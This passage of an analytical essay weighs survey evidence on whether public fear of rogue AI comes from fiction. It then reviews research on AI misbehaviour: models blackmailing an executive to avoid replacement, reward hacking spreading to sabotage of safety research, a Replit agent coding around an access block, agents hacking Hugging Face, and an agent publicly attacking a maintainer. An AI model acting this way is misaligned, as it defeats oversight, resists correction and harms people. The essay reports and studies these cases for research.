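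An effect did appear among people who had seen a lot of science fiction. These fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and more opposed still if they were asked about films first. The first difference could be due to selection, since the fans chose to watch those films. The second is harder to explain that way, because the question order was random. But it applies only to the most devoted viewers, and dividing a sample into smaller groups makes it more likely that one of them will show an effect by chance.

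The fans in the Delaware survey liked AI, while those in Young and Carpenter's study disliked autonomous weapons. Both can be true, since someone raised on *Star Trek* and *The Terminator* might want a robot assistant but oppose arming robots. Films could then affect opinions about particular uses of AI without changing general support for it.

When Young and Carpenter asked people why they opposed autonomous weapons, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. That opposition may also be less settled than polls imply. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that support in American experiments depends on the context, and that many of these experiments involve "terrorist" targets, which may raise approval.

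Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the effect of film images. They ran the experiment within the March 2020 survey, so it used the same 1,936 people as the Delaware gap and Brewer's comparisons. Everyone read a definition of AI. The researchers also randomly assigned each person one of four texts and one of four picture conditions. One group saw Siri and Alexa, another saw two friendly-looking personal robots, and a third saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. The fourth group saw no pictures.

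| Text shown with the definition | Average support for AI (0–4) |
|---|---|
| AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve problems | 2.59 |
| Both the hopeful and the alarming text | 2.55 |
| No extra text | 2.50 |
| AI brings dangers, will disrupt lives and could end humanity | 2.41 |

The only statistically clear difference in opinions was between people who read the hopeful text and those who read the alarming one, and it was small (0.18 points, or 0.17 standard deviations). Neither text clearly changed opinions compared with reading no text.

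The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. With groups of this size (about 450 to 550 people), the study had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the difference between the texts, so it could have missed a smaller one.

The text and pictures interacted. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people shown the alarming text with Skynet and Ultron, and highest, at 2.70, among those shown the hopeful text with Siri and Alexa. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people used the text to interpret the pictures. That seems plausible, but the gap of almost half a point exaggerates the effect because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, the highest and lowest would typically be about 0.3 points apart even if neither the text nor the pictures had any effect.

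Briefly seeing a picture of a Terminator is also a poor test of the effect of growing up with the films. Most participants had presumably seen similar images many times before. The picture may have changed nothing because film images don't affect opinions of AI, or because they had already shaped participants' opinions years earlier. The results fit either explanation. The experiment measured opinions immediately, so the small effect of the texts might have faded by the next day.

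Fiction can change political attitudes in experiments. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, which were not about AI in particular. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, they did not reduce trust in politics. Similarly, a film about Skynet might make viewers more willing to accept sabotage of an AI laboratory without making them more afraid of AI.

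### Beliefs about what AI wants

Brewer and Bingaman measured support for AI in general, Young and Carpenter measured opposition to a type of weapon, and Bode and colleagues asked about influence and regulation. None of these surveys or experiments asked people directly whether an AI would want to survive, resist being switched off or try to rule.

Nader and colleagues came closest to asking about rogue AI, but their survey listed "take over the world" among things AI can do, so a respondent could tick it while imagining a dictator who orders an AI to conquer neighbouring countries. Only 7% ticked "feel emotion", so most of those who thought AI could take over the world can't have been picturing a machine with feelings. The students in Budapest did describe machines with ambitions, but mostly when Vicsek and Pinter asked them for the worst future they could imagine.

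This is a serious gap, because the claim that people borrow their fear from fiction is mainly about the motives they attribute to AI. A viewer could come to believe from *2001* that computers resist being shut down and still want the government to fund AI research. A question about general support would not detect that belief. If she was already enthusiastic about AI, her answer could even suggest that the film had reassured her. Hou and colleagues did ask whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI, but their participants read articles rather than fiction.

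A better experiment would randomly assign people to watch *Terminator 2*, a film with a friendly robot or a film with no robots. Before the film, straight afterwards and some months later, they would say what they thought an AI would do if someone tried to switch it off. The experiment would need about 540 people per film, or more than 1,600 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found between their texts. Because people have already seen *Terminator 2*, a new film would be better. But many participants would still be familiar with the idea that robots rebel, including some who, like the student in Budapest, had never watched a film about it.

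## What else makes people worry about AI

Public unease about AI jumped in 2023, decades after the films that critics blame for it came out, so something newer probably contributed. The obvious candidates are expert warnings, news of real incidents, people's own use of AI, the threat to their jobs and distrust of the companies that build it. Some of these are easier to study than a lifetime of watching robot films, because researchers can show people a warning or headline they haven't seen before and measure how their views change.

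### Expert warnings

Neri and Cozman (2019) argued that experts do a lot to determine how the public sees the risks of AI. According to the summary of their view by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), experts' public statements can make people more aware of a threat such as extinction, even though the threat may come more from expert discussion than from actual events. On this account, a person could fear rogue AI without ever having seen a film about it.

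The public is more worried about AI than the average academic expert. Brauner and colleagues compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each participant rated 15 possible developments from a list of 71, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. This suggests that the public doesn't simply copy the experts, though it may mostly hear from the ones who issue warnings.

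*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 Americans with 100 people whom *Time* magazine had named as the most influential in AI. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the influential people emphasised regulation. This suggests that people don't just repeat what prominent figures tell them. But the influential people may call for regulation because they have the same fear, so the two groups' views could be closer than they look.

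A more direct test is to give people a warning and see whether they change their minds. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of the American public. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same.

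The argument that experts are worried did worst. One commenter suggests this was because it gave a 5% chance of extinction as an example. Participants' median estimate beforehand was 11%, so moving towards the experts' number would usually have meant lowering their estimate.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as AI as a second species, ranked lower. Perhaps people find human failings more believable than a machine revolt, or perhaps they already knew the revolt idea from films and so learned nothing new. However, only about 45 people saw each argument, so the ranking is very rough. An irrelevant argument about AI's contribution to music, included as a control, ranked above two of the real ones.

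### A talk at Harvard

People may take a warning more seriously when they hear it in person and can ask questions. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then put questions and counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience also asked questions.

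*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of the event's audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that nobody did much to hold AI companies back.

The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. The median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and it moved from one range to the next. The average rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their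 estimate, and two lowered it.

People who go to an evening talk about a book with that title are not typical. Even before the talk, their median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. The survey also had no control group, such as people who answered twice but heard a talk on something else. If the changes were random, about as many estimates would have fallen as risen, so 29 rises and six falls suggest that the event had some effect. But the survey can't show whether people found the arguments convincing or gave the answer they thought the speaker wanted, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

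Before the talk, newcomers gave estimates about as high as those of people who had read a great deal about the danger. They can't have got much of their worry from detailed arguments they hadn't heard. It could have come from films, the news or a general suspicion of technology, and that suspicion may also have brought them to the event. Only 16 people in the audience knew little or nothing about the arguments, so this is only weak evidence.

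### Headlines about extinction

The best evidence on warnings in the news comes from three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on ordinary readers. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

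Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about AI's present harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and the control group saw none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

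Participants then rated extinction risks, present harms and benefits. They rated whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with no headlines.

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
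| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the risk that some would look significant by chance. Three of the effects in the table remain clear after that adjustment: both increases for existential harm and the February increase for present harms. The headlines therefore made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was modest, at about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and weaker on a ten-point scale.

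The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. A real fall should have appeared again in June, when the sample was larger, but it didn't. The June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely. In every group, people still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and that those harms were more likely.

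The title of a blog post on the study, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, means that one worry tends to add to another. The February result fits this, because headlines about extinction also raised concern about present harms, but the June result is too weak to confirm it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed more cautiously that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

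This settles only a narrow version of the distraction argument, the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. Freire and colleagues point out that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a parliament with time for one AI bill, or an editor with one front page, has to choose. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor test of the effects of years of coverage.

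The experiments are also relevant to fiction, although Hoes and Gilardi didn't design them to study it. Five short news items raised people's estimate of the harm AI could do to humanity. Bingaman and colleagues found no clear effect from pictures of a Terminator and Ultron, though they measured support for AI rather than fear of catastrophe. Most people have known about killer robots since childhood, so they may learn more from a report that serious people consider the danger real than from another picture of a killer robot.

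### News of real incidents

Besides warnings about what AI might do, people may worry about what it has already done wrong. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares Swiss surveys from before and after chatbots first made the news. It finds that people became less willing to accept AI and wanted more human control, particularly in medical decisions. The paper suggests that news stories about bias and invented answers contributed, but it didn't test this. Such stories are about software making mistakes rather than machines revolting.

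In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an incident much closer to the films. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that two autonomous agents had been roaming the internet for more than four days before the attack, which involved more than 17,600 hacking actions.

That summer, a company called Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk on groups of liberal and conservative men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups. The late July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack.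 According to Engagious, people in both camps now found the danger plausible, and many were horrified.

Most people in the August groups had not heard of the attack, although the security writer Graham Cluley had told readers in July that they couldn't have failed to hear the headlines about it. An incident can evidently persuade people once they know about it, but even a dramatic one may not reach them through the news.

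The comparison between the rounds has some weaknesses. Engagious made other changes to the script, including adding an argument that AI is dehumanising, so the attack may not explain the whole difference. The discussion groups were also small and not a random sample, and Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules. The July groups had already backed all six proposed rules, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

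### Using AI

A Rutgers University survey of 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026 suggests that using AI makes little difference to how much people worry about it. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which presents the survey's results, reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. Since late 2024, the share who had used at least one major AI tool had risen from 50% to 72%, and the share who were angry about AI had risen from 19% to 30%.

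Using AI may still affect how much people worry. Enthusiasts are more likely to become daily users, so daily users may have started out less worried than everyone else and become more worried through experience. Some people also have little choice about using AI, since 31% of employed adults said their job required it.

Using AI doesn't seem to teach people much about how it works either. In a Rutgers University survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample 48%, about what people would score by guessing. People who know so little about AI may rely on what they have heard elsewhere, possibly in films.

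People's own experience gives them some grounds for distrusting AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2025, 53% of Americans said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real. But an error such as an invented book title is little reason to think that a chatbot wants to take control. In the same survey, 42% agreed that AI systems that generate text or images "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed.

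Personal experience also can't easily explain why people worry more for others than for themselves. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of respondents put AI's risk to society in the top two of five levels, while only 24% rated the risk to themselves that high. People learn about society largely from the news, from other people and perhaps from stories. But the news isn't necessarily what frightens them, because people who followed coverage of the politics and ethics of new technology supported AI research more than others did.

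### Jobs and distrust

Job loss is the most obvious way that a danger AI poses to society could become a personal one. Young people have the most years of work ahead of them, and in March 2026 a Quinnipiac University poll found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. This may help explain why concern about AI has risen so fast among people under 30, many of whom are looking for their first jobs while employers try out software that might do those jobs.

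Young adults are also losing trust in companies. Gallup (2026) found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans across all ages said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust may explain why executives' warnings had so little effect on conservatives in the first round of focus groups.

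Party politics seems to matter too. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Rutgers University found that by August 2026 the figures had almost swapped, to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while confidence among all Americans had barely changed. One likely reason is that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, so people may now judge AI partly by what they think of him.

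A campaign group, the Seismic Foundation, has tested which of these worries would move people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each question, people saw four randomly selected messages and chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition. Everyone answered 15 questions and so saw each message about three times.

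Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The authors work on AI campaigns and want public pressure for regulation. They consider extinction a real danger and aren't trying to play it down, and they hope that rules adopted to protect workers or children will also help prevent a catastrophe. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the test with different messages. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist was enough to pull down the average for the whole mental health theme. The test also measures only the relative strength of the messages, like a poll that makes people choose from a list.

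Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons why messages about extinction did poorly. One is that people avoid thinking about death, but messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, and they did better. Another is that extinction by AI is too remote from anything people have experienced. They also think films have made an AI takeover look like a superhero villain's plot. If so, fiction helps people picture the danger but makes them less likely to take it seriously. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for how these psychological effects apply to AI.

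### Film plots in the news

People usually hear about real events and expert warnings in terms borrowed from fiction. After the attack on Hugging Face, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed the story in its incident monitor as *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026). Cluley's *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face* (2026) quotes another headline, "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation", which recalls *Frankenstein*. Ortutay and Sanders's report on the AP-NORC poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), describes loss of control as "once the stuff of science fiction".

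Researchers do this too. Hoes called extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced that people worry more about present harms. One expert interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain "wonderful stories", which make their scenarios easy to talk about. A reader frightened by such a book is responding to both an expert warning and a story.

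Audiences also bring up fiction themselves. When people in the August focus groups heard about the Hugging Face incident, they mentioned *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious admits that its script may have prompted this by mentioning Hollywood and science fiction. Still, people who mention a film after hearing about an incident may be using it to make sense of what happened, and might have been alarmed without it. Most people in the July groups had presumably seen similar films, yet the conservatives among them were unmoved by talk of catastrophe.

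Films and news may also strengthen each other's effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people would fear rogue AI if they knew neither the films nor a particular AI incident in the news, 15% if they knew only the films, 20% if they knew only the incident, and 45% if they knew both. Films would then add five percentage points among people who haven't heard of the incident and 25 among those who have. No single figure could describe how much of the fear comes from films, because their effect would depend on what else people know.

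### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could look for such combinations by giving people different versions of a news report. The report would describe either a real incident or an ordinary business story about the same company. Each would appear with or without a comparison to Skynet, and with or without a warning from a scientist, making eight versions. Readers would then say what they thought an AI would do if someone tried to switch it off, and answer separate questions about jobs and misuse.

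If the comparison to Skynet raised fear even in the business story, fiction would be a source of fear in its own right. If the comparison raised fear only alongside a real incident, fiction would be amplifying the effect of the news. If the incident raised fear but the comparison did not, the film references in news reports would probably add little to readers' fear.

As a precedent, Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, had 635 Chinese adults read about AI risks in April 2026 from one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI, and then answer questions, including about their fear of AI. The study covered two kinds of risk, so each combination of risk and source had only about 53 people. Testing whether films and news strengthen each other's effects would take far more people, about 4,300 for an 80% chance of detecting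 a combined effect as small as the difference that Bingaman and colleagues found between their texts.

Readers of the plain version could still think of Skynet on their own, so a study could change the plot as well as the reference. Some people would read that an AI escaped and attacked a company, and others would read the same facts told as the story of a business that failed to contain its software. If the two groups then expected an AI to want different things, the difference would show how much the plot matters, even among people who all know *The Terminator*.

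## Whether AI systems learn to resist shutdown from stories

Developers train language models on text from the internet, including novels, film summaries and essays on whether AI will turn on people. Stories about rogue machines could therefore affect how AI systems behave as well as what people expect of them. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that AI systems misbehave partly because their training text describes AI misbehaving.

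### How a model could pick up a motive

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how a text continues. A model can predict HAL's next move more easily if it has learned what HAL is trying to do, so training on many stories teaches it how different kinds of characters act, including AIs. In post-training, developers teach the model to behave as one particular character, usually a helpful and harmless assistant.

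As an invented example, suppose the pretraining text contains 1,000 scenes in which an AI learns that someone will switch it off, and the AI resists in 700 of them. A model that had learned only to predict text would write resistance into about 70% of new scenes like these, even without a survival instinct. Post-training could bring that figure close to zero, but some of the tendency might remain if the post-training examples never included an AI facing shutdown.

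A model can learn to behave like an AI described in its training data. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on text stating, for example, that a company called Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

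Something similar happened by accident to Claude 4, a family of models from the company Anthropic. During training, the models sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's research. The cause was probably transcripts of that research, rather than fiction. The transcripts were public and had ended up in the training text. Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove the deception.

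Alex Turner, who wrote the proof about power that Thorstad criticises, now studies the hypothesis at Google DeepMind. He told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that AI systems tend to misbehave in ways that people had already described online. Those people may have predicted the misbehaviour correctly, researchers may look only for the kinds they expect, or the writing may have helped to cause it.

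### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers in a fictional shutdown scenario. Each model played Alex, an AI that handles email for an invented company, called Summit Bridge in the best-known version. Alex is told to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is adopting a global outlook, and that an executive named Kyle will replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shares this outlook. Other emails show that Kyle is having an affair.

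None of the models was told to blackmail anyone, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but did in 12% of runs after a small addition to it.

The company, the executive and the affair were all fictional, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The researchers had also deliberately closed off the alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody who could overrule him was reachable, and that his likely successors agreed with him. According to the safety report for Claude Opus 4, quoted in Fortune (2025), the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself when it had any. The 96% rate therefore applies to a model with few alternatives and does not predict how often an office AI will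 blackmail its boss.

The exercise resembles a film partly because the researchers made it dramatic on purpose. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that it was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people".

Many of the models in these tests resisted replacement, which counts against Zador and LeCun's claim that AI has no survival instinct by default. The tests show less clearly why the models resisted. Some of the models' written reasoning follows the argument about the off switch almost step by step: the goal is to serve American interests, shutdown would prevent that, so Alex must prevent shutdown. But many people have made that argument about AI online, and a model could be repeating it.

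Anthropic also tested the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, and the emails described its replacement as an improved system with the same priorities. Some models still misbehaved. Instrumental convergence explains this poorly, because the new system would have served any goal the model had. A habit of self-preservation picked up from text explains it better. In other runs the emails made clear that nobody would replace the model, but the company's new direction conflicted with its goal. Some models misbehaved then too, which a wish to survive can't explain. The misbehaviour disappeared only when Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict.

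### What Anthropic thinks caused it

A year later, Anthropic published an explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which considered three possibilities. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail. Some other part of post-training, such as practice at difficult tasks, might have had a bad side effect. Or the training in good behaviour might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

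They think the third is largely responsible. Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas Alex acts alone and sends emails. In their account, the model treats the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. In a related test, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. This is consistent with the idea that post-training taught one character to behave well and changed others less, but it doesn't show where the other characters came from.

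The case against the first two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues further trained several versions of a smaller model with rewards and found that behaviour improved. But they used only exercises aimed at making the model harmless. Their runs would not have shown it if rewards for finishing other tasks had caused the blackmail, which is the second explanation.

Most of the report is about ways to reduce the rate of misbehaviour. The obvious approach was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests, but this only lowered the rate from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the AI in the examples also explained its values and why it was refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of chats, in which the user faced a moral dilemma and the AI only gave advice, worked equally well.

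Kutasov and colleagues had a model write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how it wants Claude to behave. Many of the stories just showed an AI calmly handling a difficult conversation, and none were about blackmail. Training on both the stories and documents about the constitution also reduced an experimental model's blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories matter, and suspect that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

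Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score should be discounted somewhat, because the model had practised on very similar scenarios and often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic declined to publish its full results for that reason, in a passage that Willison reproduces. Sonnet 4.5 had also practised on very similar scenarios, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. That is still far below Sonnet 4's 79%, so most of the improvement is probably real.

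None of this shows that stories caused the blackmail, though Anthropic believes something close to that. Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* quotes the company's post on X, which named "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" as the original source of the behavior. The technical report is more tentative, saying that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

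Kutasov and colleagues tested whether adding good text improves behaviour, not whether stories about evil AI cause misbehaviour. The advice chats contained no stories about AI and still corrected most of the misbehaviour. If several unrelated remedies work, the success of one is weak evidence about the cause. A direct test would have to compare a model that had seen text about evil AI in pretraining with one that had not.

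### Models trained with and without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had already made this comparison with four small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. They trained one on ordinary internet text. For another, they filtered out nearly all discussion of AI, from technical papers to characters like HAL, which meant replacing about 9% of the text. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave badly for one model and well for the other.

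The models then responded to 4,174 short scenarios, each with an acceptable option and a misaligned one that would help an AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or pursue a similar goal. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
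| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is the best evidence so far that what people write about AI affects how AI behaves. The filtered model is the most relevant to the blackmail tests because it was trained without the kind of text that Anthropic blames. Filtering removed about a third of the misaligned choices in the first set of scenarios (14 points out of 45) and almost half in the second. The rest must have other sources, perhaps ordinary writing about people. Some may also have been due to confusion, since a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned option half the time.

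Adding more text about badly behaved AI had a much weaker effect, a rise from 45% to 51%. This small rise didn't appear in the other scenarios, and Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so chance may account for part of it.

Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. However, when they added such text only towards the end of pretraining, the worse behaviour persisted after post-training.

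The study can't show that fiction in particular is to blame, because the filter removed news and research along with novels, and the invented documents included mock papers and textbook chapters as well as science fiction passages and film summaries. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues used only stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and these helped far less than the main documents. Most of the words in a long story go to plot and scenery, and small models may not be able to apply a lesson from such a story to a question about shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues got better results with stories in larger models. An essay on AI risk may still teach a model more about misbehaving than *The Terminator* does.

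These models are also far too weak to run a company's email, and choosing between two written options is very different from carrying out a threat.

The argument for dismissing fear of rogue AI as borrowed from fiction rests on the premise that stories would spread the fear whether or not the danger was real. If the hypothesis is even partly right, stories also make AI more likely to misbehave, so they contribute to the danger as well as the fear. People who got their fear from films would then be somewhat right, though by accident.

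### Rewards and ordinary human coercion

Writers who describe AI takeovers have a stake in this question. AI Futures Project wrote *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* in reply to people who told the group that its scenario *AI 2027* might help cause what it warns about. The reply appeared before either of the studies above.

The group argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and it shares the company's interest in animal rights, which few fictional robots have. The group also expects companies to rely more and more on training that rewards AI for solving hard problems, and thinks this will teach AI to put success first. Its example is an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file it had been told not to edit. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote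 a separate program to get around the block, then tried to talk users into making the change.

The group describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on fake documents that called it a habitual cheat. Claude then cheated more, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect. The group adds that one more scenario would be a tiny fraction of the text models are trained on, and that companies could filter out such material if it turned out to matter.

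The later evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the benefit of text about well-behaved AI survived post-training, which would not be expected from the group's argument. The damage from text about badly behaved AI did not survive when that text was spread throughout pretraining, as the group would predict. A reader of the post had meanwhile objected that a model may fall back on characters it learned earlier when it is in situations unlike those in post-training. Anthropic later made this its main explanation. Both sides could be right if post-training governs ordinary chats and older habits show in the unusual cases it missed.

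Rewards can also produce misbehaviour by themselves. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Models that learned to cheat at programming went on to sabotage safety research, among other things. Standard safety training made them behave in chats but not when they worked as agents, a gap that Kutasov and colleagues also found.

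But text also contributed to this. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers trained the models on documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. Apparently the models had learned from human writing what sort of character cheats, and then adopted that character's other traits.

The researcher Jan Betley and his colleagues found a more dramatic example by accident. As Quanta Magazine reported in 2025, they trained a model to write computer code with security holes, and it began to say that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans. The new training data was about code, so the model presumably picked up these ideas in pretraining. If so, stories can shape what a model says even when other training triggers the behavior. Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining on text about well-behaved AI would prevent bad behavior from spreading beyond a narrow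 training task in this way, and it didn't.

Anthropic has since deliberately trained a model to seek reward. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, describes this as a test of how bad the model's behaviour could get. Because Anthropic set out to misalign the model, the experiment shows what rewards can do but not what caused the blackmail in 2025.

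Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, think the blackmail can be explained without evil robots or faulty rewards. Human writing is full of coercion in respectable forms, such as ultimatums, debt traps, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. They see blackmail as the extreme end of the same range, because one side has power over the other and sets terms, in this case for keeping quiet. Models are usually cooperative because most human writing is, but they think a model that is under threat and holds a secret will tend to do what people have often done in that position.

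Sornette and colleagues offer no experiment, but the details of the test fit their account. HAL and Skynet kill people but don't blackmail anyone. Threats to expose an affair are more typical of thrillers and soap operas about humans. The 31% of misaligned choices that remained after Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI is also consistent with models learning from ordinary human text. But Sornette and colleagues can't easily explain why the filter helped at all, since it left in nearly all the text about human coercion.

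If AI systems learn to resist shutdown by imitating people, removing every robot story from the internet would not make them safe. This supports the view that the concern has grounds outside fiction, though Omohundro and Bostrom gave a different reason for it, which was that a system planning toward a goal would work out that it needs to stay on.

### Failures unlike the films

Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident in which a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected a contribution from an AI agent. Although nobody was trying to switch it off, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

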